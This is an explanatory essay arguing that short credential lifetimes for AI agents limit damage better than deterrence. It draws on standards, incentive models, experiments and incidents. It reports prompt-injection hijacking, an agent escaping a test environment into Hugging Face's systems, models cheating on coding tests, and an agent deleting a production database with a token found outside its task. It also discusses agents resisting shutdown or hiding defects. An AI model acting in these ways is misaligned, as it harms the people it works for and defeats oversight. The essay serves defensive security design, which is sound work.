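# Short credential lifetimes for AI agents as damage limitation rather than deterrence

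## What is a short-lived credential, and what is damage limitation?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next step and then carries out that step through other software, for example by querying a database, sending an email or changing a file. The services it uses require a credential before they act on a request. A credential is data, such as a token, key or certificate, that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. Some credentials work until somebody cancels them, while others expire at a set time, often within minutes or hours of being issued. A credential's lifetime (T), also called its time to live (TTL), is the time from its issue to its expiry.

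Security engineers have long favoured short credential lifetimes, mainly as protection against theft. An AI agent with a valid credential may also do harm itself, because an outsider has misled it or because it pursues an objective that its owners do not share. One possible response is deterrence, which means making misconduct unattractive to whoever is considering it. Deterrence works only on an agent that foresees a penalty and cares about it, and an AI agent may do neither. Damage limitation means reducing the harm that misconduct can do, whatever the motive. The case for short lifetimes examined here is based on damage limitation.

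### One agent, one task

Suppose a company has an agent match a month of supplier invoices against the payments in its accounting database. The job starts at 9:00 and will run into the afternoon. The agent starts without a credential for the database, so it has to get one from an issuer, the system that creates and renews credentials.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how this first step should work. The issuer collects evidence about the agent and its surroundings, such as which platform launched it and whether its software matches an approved version, and compares that evidence with the company's policy. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, what the credential contains and how long it lasts. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards,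 has since adopted the draft.

An agent seems to need a credential in order to ask for one. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call this the bootstrap paradox in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They resolve it by separating a basic identity, which establishes what program is running, from the permission to act, which the issuer grants only after looking at the user, the policy and the request.

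The agent typically receives a signed token. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that a token must include the issuer, the user or program it describes, the service that should accept it, the time of issue, the period in which it is valid, and a digital signature over the whole token. The guidance recommends that access tokens last no more than one hour, and less for riskier resources. The invoice agent's token names the accounting database and is valid from 9:00 to 10:00.

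The agent now sends its queries with the token attached. The database is the verifier, the service that checks a credential before allowing an action. The software around the language model attaches the token. Kasselman and colleagues say the model itself must have no access to credentials, so that nobody can trick it into disclosing them.

At 9:50 the agent asks for a new credential to replace the one that is about to expire. This is called renewal, and it gives the issuer a chance to repeat its checks and to refuse. In this example the agent renews every 50 minutes, gets its last token at 13:10 and finishes the job at 13:50. The token expires automatically at 14:10. To end access at 13:50, the company would have needed revocation, which means cancelling a credential before it expires.

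### Why expiry needs no message and revocation does

To check expiry, the database needs the token, a clock and the issuer's public key, which it can fetch in advance and use for every token the issuer signs. The database uses the key to confirm that the signature matches the token's contents, so an attacker cannot simply change the expiry time from 10:00 to 18:00. It then compares the expiry time with the current time. It does not contact the issuer during the check. The clock must be roughly right, because if it runs five minutes slow, the database will accept the token for five minutes too long.

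Revoking a token does not change the token itself. Its signature still matches and its validity window is still open, so a verifier that has not been notified of the revocation will keep accepting it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), part of a widely used family of standards for giving programs limited access to a service, describes how a revocation can reach verifiers. In one design, the token is only a reference, and the verifier checks it with the issuer. This adds a query to every request, but revocation takes effect at the next one. In another design, the token is self-contained, like the invoice agent's, and an issuer that wants to revoke it immediately needs a separate channel to the verifiers. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that some servers may have received a revocation while others have not. Revocation latency (R) is the time from the order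 to revoke until the last verifier stops accepting the credential.

They also mention issuing short-lived tokens and letting the agent renew them. An issuer can then cut off the agent by no longer issuing tokens, without having to contact any verifier. Galluzzo and Regenscheid likewise note that a provider can interrupt the supply of tokens without having to make each one revocable. They add that when many valid tokens derive from one compromised identity, cutting off all of them may be "extremely complicated if not technically impossible". After an issuer refuses renewal, however, any token the agent already holds keeps working until it expires.

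### A static API key beside a one-hour token

The company could have set this up faster with a static API key, a secret string that the accounting service generates once and a developer pastes into the agent's configuration. The agent would not renew such a key at 9:50, and nothing would happen at 14:10. The key would still work next month, for the agent or for anyone else who had found it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article on agent identity, warns that people leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that a static key does not prove who is using it. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an "antipattern" for agents.

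GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, quantifies the difference in lifetime. A key valid for 90 days is usable for up to 7,776,000 seconds and a 15-minute token for up to 900, so the key can last 8,640 times as long. It can last 2,160 times as long as a one-hour token. These lifetimes are the most time a thief could have, and one who steals the 90-day key on its last day has at most a day to use it.

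Comparing a typical one-hour token with a typical API key also slightly overstates the benefit of short lifetimes, because the token has other advantages unrelated to its lifetime. The key often grants access to everything the service offers, whereas the token may permit only a few operations. Some tokens also work only for a client that can prove it holds a matching private key. A plain bearer token, even one that lasts only an hour, works for anyone who presents it before it expires.

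A credential's scope is the set of actions it permits, and it can vary independently of the credential's lifetime. A one-hour token with full administrative rights could let the invoice agent erase the ledger soon after receiving it, while a thief could do very little with a year-long key that can only read published exchange rates. Scopes are often coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a permission to send email, which does not specify the recipient, the content or the task the message is meant to serve. Shortening the token's lifetime does not narrow that permission while the token is valid.

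### Zero trust

Short lifetimes fit into a broader approach to security called zero trust. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's reference text on the subject, defines it as a set of ideas for making accurate access decisions on each request, with the least privilege needed, on a network that the organisation regards as compromised. The organisation grants access to each resource per session, and neither an earlier login nor approval for a different resource is enough to authorise a new request. Requests from inside the organisation's own network must meet the same security requirements as those from outside. The rules apply to applications and other non-human entities as well as to people, so they cover agents.

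Rose and colleagues accept that a system may have evaluated trust "sometime recently" rather than at the moment of a transaction. With a self-contained token, the lifetime determines how old that evaluation can get. When the accounting database accepts the token at 9:49, it is relying in part on checks that the issuer made at 9:00. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind a checkpoint to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed the screening counts as trusted, and they want that area to be as small as possible. A credential similarly extends trust from an earlier check, for the minutes until it expires.

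### Three ways for a credential to end up in misuse

How much a short lifetime helps depends on who is misusing the credential and whether they can renew it.

A short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen credential when the thief cannot renew it. Suppose an intruder finds the invoice agent's first token in a log file at 9:40. The intruder can query the database until the token expires at 10:00. The agent's renewal at 9:50 doesn't help the intruder, because the new token goes to the agent. *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0* (Flanagan, 2024) describes a case where this limit may not hold. Many systems handle renewal with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who takes only the access token can use it until it expires, but one who also takes the refresh token can keep renewing unless the issuer has some further protection,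 such as tying the refresh token to one device.

A hijacked holder is an agent that misbehaves but can still renew its credentials as normal. For example, one of the supplier invoices might contain hidden text telling the agent to copy every supplier's bank details to an outside address, and the agent might obey. This is prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent reads. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a way around authorisation, because the agent uses its own valid authority to carry out the attacker's instruction. Keeping tokens away from the language model does not prevent the attack, because the attacker never needs to see one.

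Expiry limits the damage much less here. At 9:50 the issuer finds the approved software running on the expected machine and renews the token, unless its checks detect the change in behaviour. If the hijacking begins at 9:40 and the company notices at 13:00, it can tell the issuer to refuse the next renewal. The agent's current token dates from 12:20 and lasts until 13:20, so misuse is possible for three hours and 40 minutes. For most of that time, the one-hour lifetime does not limit the misuse, but it does guarantee that access ends within an hour of the last renewal, even if the company cannot revoke the token.

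A defecting agent acts against the people it works for in pursuit of its own objective, with no outsider involved. As long as it can renew its credential, expiry has the same effect on it as on an agent that an attacker has misled, so the term "hijacked holder" covers both where only renewal matters. The defecting agent needs a separate term when discussing deterrence, because a stolen copy or a prompt injection usually involves a person whom the threat of punishment might deter, while a defecting agent is itself the only party to deter.

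### What expiry does

Expiry limits how long a credential can be misused. A stolen copy of a credential with lifetime T can be used for at most the time remaining when it was stolen. If the holder can renew the credential, expiry limits misuse only once the issuer refuses to renew it, after which the holder has at most T left.

Expiry limits how long a credential can be misused, but it does not reduce the temptation to misuse it or the harm each action can do. For the purposes of the damage-limitation argument, an agent that would misuse a 90-day key has the same reasons to misuse a one-hour token, and a command to delete the ledger does as much damage with either. Expiry makes misuse less likely only in that it prevents some leaks from leading to it. An intruder who finds a one-hour token in last month's log may be as willing as ever to misuse it, but the token has already expired.

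The cap does not depend on why the holder is misbehaving, because the verifier compares an expiry time with a clock. The result is the same for a thief, a misled agent and an agent whose motives nobody understands.

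## Why not rely on deterring AI agents?

A company can rarely be sure that a penalty will deter an AI agent. When deterrence does work, it protects better than expiry because it prevents the damage, whereas an agent that loses access at 10:00 may have already erased a ledger at 9:05.

### How likely must detection be?

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, state what would have to be true for penalties to keep an AI system in line. They assign a utility, a number for how strongly the system prefers an outcome, to each of three outcomes. U(default) is the value of behaving, U(unacceptable) is the value of misbehaving successfully, and U(caught) is the value of trying and getting caught. P is the chance of getting caught when the system uses the best strategy available to it. They expect the system to behave if

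U(default) > U(unacceptable) × (1 − P) + U(caught) × P

The right-hand side is the average value of misbehaving. Suppose the invoice agent could divert a payment, and that behaving is worth 10 to it, diverting the payment successfully is worth 100, and getting caught is worth −50. At P = 0.5, trying to divert the payment is worth 50 − 25 = 25, more than the 10 from behaving. At P = 0.6, it is worth 40 − 30 = 10, the same as behaving, so P must exceed 0.6 to deter the agent. The table shows how far this threshold moves when the other numbers change.

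| Situation | Behaving | Success | Caught | P must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty hurts the agent | 10 | 100 | −50 | 0.6 |
| Getting caught costs it nothing | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.9 |
| It also gains nothing by behaving | 0 | 100 | 0 | No P below 1 is enough |
| Success is worth far more | 10 | 10,000 | −50 | 0.994 |

The third row could describe an agent that the company is about to retire. Such an agent gains nothing by behaving and loses nothing if caught, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

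A company can affect the condition by making good behavior more rewarding, making detection more likely, making the penalty worse or reducing what the agent gains from success. Clymer and colleagues consider, for example, promising AI systems control of a large server after a few years of good work, but they point out that this could also give a system more means to do harm. The reward might not be enough anyway, since a system that wants to change the world dramatically may be in the situation shown in the table's last row.

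A more precise proposal is to train a system to maximise a number between 0 and 1 that it can observe. The developer sets the number to 0.9 by default, raises it towards 1 when the system completes its task, and sets it to 0 if it catches the system in serious misconduct. Since success can add at most 0.1, any P above 0.1 is enough. That is much easier to achieve than 0.6, but the developer must first establish that the system maximises this number and has no other goal. Clymer and colleagues think that assumptions about an AI system's motives are generally hard to justify, and rate incentive arguments as weak to moderate in strength.

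An AI agent acts on its own estimate of the chance that it will be caught. A company might catch nine in ten attempts at misuse, but if the agent believes the company catches only one in ten, the company's good record will not deter it.

### When the agent is not weighing the penalty

Deterrence, as Clymer and colleagues describe it, requires a system with preferences, meaning one that behaves roughly as if it were maximising expected utility. They think the most dangerous systems meet this condition, because a system that pursues a bad outcome intelligently shows a preference for it. But an agent can misuse a credential in many ways without intelligently pursuing a bad outcome.

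An agent may cause damage by mistake. If the invoice agent mistakes the live database for a test copy and clears it, it did not know it was doing anything wrong, so it never weighed the gain against the penalty. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives often target the wrong problem for this reason. A chief executive who enriches themselves at the shareholders' expense has the wrong motive, while a customer service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation lacks competence. More capable agents should make fewer such errors, so motives would account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

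A prompt injection can make an agent pursue an outsider's goal. If hidden text in an invoice leads the agent to send suppliers' bank details to an attacker, the attacker benefits and loses little when the company shuts the agent down. Criminal law might deter the attacker, but that depends on how likely the police are to find someone who may be in another country.

The agent may also have no future to lose. The invoice agent's job ends at 13:50 whether it behaves or not. DeBardeleben (2026) notes in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that a call to a language model often keeps no memory of earlier calls unless developers build in that continuity. Threatening to exclude the agent from next month's work has no obvious force if nothing in the agent carries over to next month.

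Finally, an agent's preferences may not be stable enough to calibrate a penalty. A penalty usually comes later than the gain, so its effect depends on how much the agent discounts the future. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, measured this discounting in seven models using a questionnaire designed for people, with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Adding a sentence about being under pressure raised the discount rate 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold when it followed the model's first set of answers. Ozer and Nti conclude that the models were mostly responding to a conversational cue, treating the repeated question as a request for a different answer. The choices were hypothetical, so the results may not predict how an agent would weigh real consequences, but they give little reason to treat patience as a fixed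 property of a model.

### Who bears the consequences?

Penalties for people take away things they value, such as money, freedom and reputation. Kolt argues that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence could deter them. Ending the relationship, as an employer does by dismissing someone, can also be difficult. Shutting down an agent may be costly when a business depends on it, and some agents may be able to resist.

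DeBardeleben uses "accountability asymmetry" to mean that the consequences of an agent's action fall on the people and institutions around it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, but either change might hide a real problem. A scientist tempted to do the same knows that it could damage their career. The agent may predict that the change will hide the problem, but it has no career to protect.

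If the agent takes the shortcut, the institution can retrain the model, restrict its tools or shut it down. These measures may prevent a repetition, but they put no pressure on the agent when it chose. Similarly, legal liability gives the company a reason to take care, but it affects the agent only through what the company does in advance. DeBardeleben therefore wants companies to respond to their liability with controls that operate before or during an action, such as narrow permissions, independent approval and a way to stop the agent from outside. A short credential lifetime is one such control.

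In July 2026, during an internal security evaluation at OpenAI, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben objects to calling this a model going rogue, because the agent was still pursuing the benchmark solutions that OpenAI had set it to find. To deter the agent, a penalty would have had to outweigh success on the benchmark in its choices.

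A developer could try to make deterrence work by building an agent that values its own money or survival, but Kolt and DeBardeleben both think this could backfire. An agent with its own financial interests would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled somebody else's money, and preventing such conflicts is one of the main purposes of the law on human agents. An agent that valued its freedom or survival would have a reason to resist shutdown. DeBardeleben adds that it might hide its defects to keep its authority, so trying to recreate punishment would turn "a delegation problem into an evasion problem". In terms of the condition above, making U(caught) worse can also lead the agent to try harder to lower P.

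### The case that incentives can work

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that an AI agent can respond to incentives without resembling a person. AI agents already adapt to obstacles. If one method fails, an agent tries another, and if the local computer is slow, it may move the work to the cloud. A penalty is another obstacle, and it can affect the agent's behaviour as long as it hinders the agent's goal and the agent learns about it. The agent does not have to be conscious or care about the law.

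An agent that reconciles invoices needs access to the database, so it has a reason to avoid conduct that would end that access, even if it does not value access for its own sake. This is a good answer to the point about money and freedom. It works less well for an agent that will achieve its goal before the penalty arrives, and it does not help with errors. Arbel and colleagues also accept that agents are not yet perfectly rational.

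They add a demanding condition of their own, that the penalty must reach the right agent. They illustrate it with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, punishing only one achieves nothing, so the law must punish both.

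A company that runs twenty copies of the invoice agent has the same difficulty. If the copies share a goal, shutting one down does little to hinder that goal, because nineteen others can continue. If each copy cares only about its own task, penalising the wrong one has no effect on the culprit. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It would hold the money and computing power that the systems need, so a court could penalise them by taking some of it away. They expect the systems in control to share that control only with others that have the same goals. Over time, this would make each corporation a coherent target for penalties, which a company issuing credentials today does not have.

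### How models respond to fines and audits

Experiments give each side some support. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation applied to the purchase, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The experiment varied the wording of the rule and what the model knew about enforcement. Fines ranged from $2,400 with an audit unlikely to $7,200 with an audit likely. The smallest fine only equalled the saving, so breaking the rule in that case saved money on average.

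A small fine made Google's Gemini 3 Flash much less compliant than no fine, which should not happen if the model were weighing costs and benefits. When the rule was worded as a requirement, the model complied in every trial that counted if the prompt mentioned no fine, in 34% with the small fine, and in 100% with the largest. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, in which parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. Each setting had at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but the 66-point drop is well outside the margin of error.

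Other models behaved differently. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B complied in every counted trial of the required rule, both with no fine and with the small fine. GLM 4.7 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did not comply reliably under any combination of wording and enforcement. When the fine was small and the rule was worded as neutral information, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but 92% of the time when told that another company had been fined. With the same wording and fine, and no further instruction to obey the law, an urgent deadline brought every model's compliance down to 9% or less.

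The company would have paid these fines, so the experiment tested whether a model considers its employer's costs, not how it responds to a penalty on itself. The results still show a practical problem for deterrence. An agent must know about a penalty to be deterred by it, but Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the amount of the fine out of the prompt for models that treat a fine as a price.

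Ozer and Nti tested the effect of detection more directly. They gave models 20 coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. In half of the attempts, they included a notice that a human auditor would review every change to the model's files. The notice reduced cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 97% of attempts to 75%, and by the Chinese model Kimi K3 from 57 of 60 to 26 of 60. It had little effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time, and two Claude models never cheated.

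The results for individual models are exploratory. In Ozer and Nti's preregistered analysis, which did not include Kimi or Gemini, the overall effect of the notice was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even the models that responded to the notice kept cheating in a large share of attempts. A plain instruction had a much larger effect. When the researchers told the models that the specification took priority and that they should report any conflict, all seven stopped cheating, in all 280 attempts. Much of the cheating seems to have depended on how the models understood the task, which a higher chance of detection does not necessarily change.

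The evidence supports Arbel and colleagues on the narrow point that some AI agents respond to penalties and detection, but it does not support relying on that response. A company would need to know how its own model reacts in the specific conditions of the job, and a penalty that is too small could make matters worse.

### What prison can do when deterrence fails

Economists have studied a similar choice in criminal justice. Prison can deter people from crime, and it can also incapacitate offenders, which means directly preventing their crimes by locking them up. *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* (Shavell, 2014) compares the two.

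In the model, people live for two periods and decide at the start of each whether to commit a crime, unless they are in prison. A crime gives the offender a benefit b and causes a larger harm h. The police catch an offender with probability P. Each period in prison imposes suffering d on the prisoner and costs the state k. In one of Shavell's examples, b = 10, d = 20, k = 5 and h = 100.

An older person has one period left, so prison can inflict at most 20 in suffering. The expected penalty is 20P, which matches the benefit of 10 when P is 0.5. A young person can get two periods, which means 40 in suffering plus the loss of the 10 they would have gained from a second crime. Their expected penalty is 50P, so a P of 0.2 is enough to deter them, but below that no available sentence deters anyone. An agent that expects to lose its credential might weigh its lost opportunities as the young person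 does.

Prison can still be worthwhile below that point, because a young offender in prison cannot commit the second crime. Imprisoning them for both periods costs 2(d + k) = 50. Preventing the second crime saves h − b = 90, since Shavell counts the offender's benefit against the harm. Each young offender caught therefore brings a net saving of 40. The general condition is

2(d + k) < h − b

The condition does not depend on P, because the cost of prison and the saving both arise only when the police catch somebody. In this sense, incapacitation can be worthwhile however low the chance of a sanction. But a low P makes the total saving small. It averages 4 per young person at P = 0.1 and 0.4 at P = 0.01, and society still has to cover the cost of policing out of that. The condition would fail if each crime did a harm of 40, because preventing one would save only 30, less than the 50 that a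 sentence costs.

Shavell's main result is that incapacitation can be the better policy even for people whom the state could deter. Suppose policing costs 1 if it catches 10% of offenders, 88 if it catches 20% and 179 if it catches 50%. Adding the net harm from crime and the cost of prison gives totals of 177, 178 and 179, so catching 10% gives the lowest total. Shavell chose these numbers to make the point, and the totals differ only slightly. The same reasoning applies to AI agents where close monitoring is expensive. Even if a company could deter an agent by checking everything it does, limiting the agent's access might be the better choice.

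### Where the comparison with prison breaks down

Prison follows a finding of guilt, and Shavell assumes that the police never imprison an innocent person. Expiry applies to every agent without such a finding, which makes it stronger than prison in one respect. A stolen copy of a token expires even if the company never learns of the theft, so the protection holds at P = 0. A hijacked agent is closer to Shavell's offender, because somebody usually has to detect the misuse before its renewals are stopped.

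Another difference is that short lifetimes make every agent renew its credential, including the honest ones, whereas in Shavell's model only offenders go to prison. If a company runs 1,000 agents and an intruder steals a token from one of them, shorter lifetimes are worthwhile only if the harm they prevent in that case outweighs the burden of the extra renewals for all 1,000. The burden on each honest agent is normally slight, because it gets a new credential and carries on working. A company can therefore reasonably apply expiry to agents it has no reason to suspect, even though imprisoning people without suspicion would be indefensible.

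Shavell also mentions the economist Isaac Ehrlich's argument that new criminals may replace those in prison. If the police lock up car thieves, the demand for stolen cars may draw in others. Similarly, an intruder whose stolen token has expired may go back to the log it came from and find a new one. Expiry then only interrupts the misuse, and the company still has to close the leak.

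## How much harm fits within one credential lifetime?

An intruder with a stolen copy of a token can use it until it expires, so the possible damage depends on how much the intruder can do in that time. The simplest way to estimate this is to count the actions the intruder could take.

### The most actions that fit

Suppose an intruder copies a token with lifetime T when the token is already a seconds old. It has T − a seconds left, so at v actions a second the intruder can carry out v(T − a) actions before the verifier starts refusing the token. The worst case is a theft at the moment of issue, when a = 0. This gives an upper bound:

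actions ≤ vT

If a token with lifetime T is equally likely to be stolen at any point in its life, the thief has T/2 left on average, enough for vT/2 actions at a rate of v. At two actions a second, a one-hour token allows at most 7,200 actions and 3,600 on average. A five-minute token allows at most 600, and 300 on average.

The average depends on how the token is stolen. The invoice agent replaces its token after 50 minutes, so an intruder who copies the token currently in use gets one with between 10 and 60 minutes left, or 35 minutes on average, which allows 4,200 actions. If the agent logs each new token and the intruder is watching the log, the intruder gets almost the full hour every time.

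The speed v is harder to determine than T. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of requests within seconds. The agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was far slower on average, at about 17,600 actions over several days.

The bound also depends on how fast a thief can act, which may be much faster than the agent. A thief can present a plain bearer token from a thousand machines at once. If each machine sends two requests a second, the bound for a one-hour token rises from 7,200 actions to 7.2 million. A company can prevent this with a rate limit, which makes the database refuse requests beyond a set number per second for any one token, however many machines send them.

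### When most of the harm comes early

Harm is proportional to the number of actions only if each action does about the same amount of harm. That may be roughly true of an intruder who copies customer records of similar value one at a time. An intruder who knows where the most valuable data is will probably take it first, so each later action adds less harm.

A simple formula for this second pattern is

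harm after time t = H(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here H is the total harm the credential makes possible, and τ (tau) sets how quickly the intruder does it. At every moment, the intruder does harm at a rate equal to the remaining harm divided by τ. By t = τ, the intruder has done 63% of the total.

The table uses an illustrative τ of one minute and a speed of two actions per second. The averages again assume that the token is stolen at a random point in its life. The average harm is H[1 − (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))].

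| Lifetime | Most actions | Average actions | Most harm | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7,200 | 3,600 | Almost 100% | 98% |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 300 | 99% | 80% |
| 1 minute | 120 | 60 | 63% | 37% |
| 10 seconds | 20 | 10 | 15% | 8% |

Cutting the lifetime from an hour to five minutes removes 92% of the possible actions but less than 1% of the worst-case harm. The average harm falls by more, from 98% to 80%, because some thefts now happen when the token has only about a minute left. To prevent most of the harm, the company would need a lifetime well under a minute.

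The result is very different if the harm builds up slowly. With a τ of one day, a one-hour token allows at most 4.1% of the harm and a five-minute token 0.35%, so making the lifetime twelve times shorter reduces the maximum harm almost twelvefold. A shorter lifetime therefore helps most when it is short compared with the time the harm takes.

Some attacks also start slowly, because the intruder first has to find out what the credential gives access to. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway, which hosts other companies' software and databases. At 07:28 UTC on 20 October 2026, an attacker used a flaw in Railway's build system to steal a credential that its build servers use. The attacker tried the credential on various internal systems and at first failed, but later gained access to records of other customers' builds and a copy of Railway's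 source code. An alert reached an engineer at 13:58, and Railway revoked and replaced the credential at 17:28, ten hours after the theft.

If that credential had lasted one hour, the stolen copy would have stopped working by 08:28 at the latest. It might have expired before the attacker used it, forcing them to steal another. How much harm this would have prevented depends on when in those ten hours the attacker took the data, and on how easily they could have read a new credential through the same flaw, which was still open. Attackers who use AI agents to explore are also less likely to start slowly. Cooper and colleagues write that the attacker used agents to search the stolen source code for further weaknesses, which sped up the rest of the attack.

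### A database gone in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database with a single request. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send the deletion request. The volume held the live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored on the volume.

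Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete anything. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token was long-lived and gave access to everything in the account. Crane complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that it did, but accepts that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

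Nobody could have revoked the token in time. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had finished more than nine minutes earlier. Even a ten-second lifetime would not have helped if the agent had received the token just before using it, because the deletion took only one action.

A short lifetime would probably have helped in this case for a different reason. The agent found the token in a file where somebody had left it after earlier work. If the token had lasted an hour, it would probably have expired by then, and the request would have failed. The case is therefore good evidence against leaving long-lived tokens on disk, but it also shows how little a short lifetime limits the harm from a token that is still valid.

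Before Railway recovered the data, Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately, with no way to undo them. Abdelwahab reports that the 48-hour delay now applies to both. With that delay, noticing the deletion within ten minutes would have been early enough to stop it. A delay doesn't protect against copying, because an intruder keeps copied data after the credential expires.

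Deletion can also take longer than a single request. In September 2026, a developer claimed that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. At a steady rate, that is 468 files a second, so cutting off access after one minute would have saved about 20,000 files, and after five minutes, none. This is weaker evidence because it rests on a Reddit post that no longer exists, and because the files were on the developer's own machine, so deleting them didn't depend on a token that could expire.

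### Limiting actions instead of time

If a fast agent can do too much even in a short time, an issuer can limit the number of actions. South, who considers expiry alone "ill-suited for high-velocity agents", proposed this in 2025 for cases where an agent passes some of its authority to other agents and the issuer cannot be sure a revocation will reach them all. Each credential would allow a fixed number of operations, so agents could do only a predictable amount of damage if revocation were delayed.

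An operation limit (n) caps how many actions a credential allows before the holder must renew it. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) works out what such a limit guarantees and compares it with three other ways of ending access. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, borrows the idea from computer hardware. Processors keep local copies of data, and a copy goes out of date when another processor changes the original. Similarly, a token is a copy of a permission that the issuer may have since withdrawn.

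Parakhin asks how many actions an agent can still carry out after the issuer decides to revoke its permission:

- With expiry alone, the agent can continue until its credential runs out. It can carry out at most vT actions, if the issuer revokes the permission just after issuing the credential.
- With periodic checks, the agent continues until its next check with the issuer. The most it can do is v times the sum of the check interval and the network delay.
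- With immediate notification, the issuer sends out the revocation at once, and the agent can act only until the message arrives. The limit is v times the network delay.
- With an operation limit, the agent can carry out at most n actions.

To see why the last bound holds, suppose the agent has used k of its n operations when the issuer revokes its permission. It can carry out the remaining n − k and then has to ask for a new credential, which the issuer refuses. Since n − k is never more than n, the bound holds at any speed, though a faster agent reaches the limit sooner.

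The difference between a time limit and an operation limit grows with speed. In one minute, a person making one request a second can make 60 requests, while an agent making 10,000 a second, which Parakhin gives as the scale of a large cloud service, can make 600,000. An operation limit of 50 stops both after 50 requests.

Parakhin distinguishes an operation limit from a rate limit. After a revocation, an agent under a rate limit can continue at the permitted speed until its credential expires. An agent that reaches its operation limit has to go back to the issuer, which can then stop it.

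### Parakhin's simulation

Parakhin tested the four methods in a simulation that divides time into steps called ticks. In each tick, the agents act, the issuer processes any revocations and the network delivers messages. The program counts an action as unauthorised if the issuer has already revoked the permission for it. Parakhin ran each method ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 120 runs.

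The main scenario has one agent that synchronises a customer database at 100 actions per tick. The issuer revokes the agent's permission at tick 0, when a credential with a 60-tick lifetime still has all 60 ticks left. The network delay is 5 ticks, and the operation limit is 50. Under periodic checks, the agent contacts the issuer every 23 ticks.

| How access ends | Unauthorised actions after revocation |
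|---|---|
| Expiry after 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Periodic checks every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Immediate notification | 500 |
| Operation limit of 50 | 50 |

All ten runs gave the same numbers because nothing in this scenario is random. Parakhin takes the exact match with the formulas as confirming the bounds, and calls the 120-fold gap between expiry and the operation limit the central empirical result.

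The match between the simulation and the formulas is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that always takes 100 actions per tick for 60 ticks will take 6,000 actions, so the simulation mainly confirms that the program follows the formulas. The match for periodic checks also depends on an inconsistency. Parakhin calculates the expected result as 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400, using a network delay of 1 tick, but the scenario's delay is 5 ticks, which gives a limit of 2,800. The simulated 2,400 is below that limit.

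The 120-fold gap is vT/n, or 100 × 60 / 50, so it depends on the action rate, credential lifetime and operation limit chosen. With an operation limit of 500, the gap would be 12-fold. If the agent took one action per tick, expiry would allow 60 unauthorised actions and the operation limit would allow 50.

Renewals increase by the same factor. At 100 actions per tick, an agent limited to 50 actions per credential renews twice per tick, whereas an agent with a 60-tick credential renews once every 60 ticks. Parakhin puts the overhead at 2% for a limit of 50, since one action in 50 requires a renewal, and at 10% for a limit of 10. The slowdown could be much larger, because the same estimate assumes that a renewal takes one tick. If the agent had to wait for each renewal, it would work for half a tick and then wait a full tick, and its speed would fall from 100 actions per tick to about 33. It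 could avoid the wait by renewing early, but then it might hold two valid credentials at once and could carry out up to 100 actions after a revocation.

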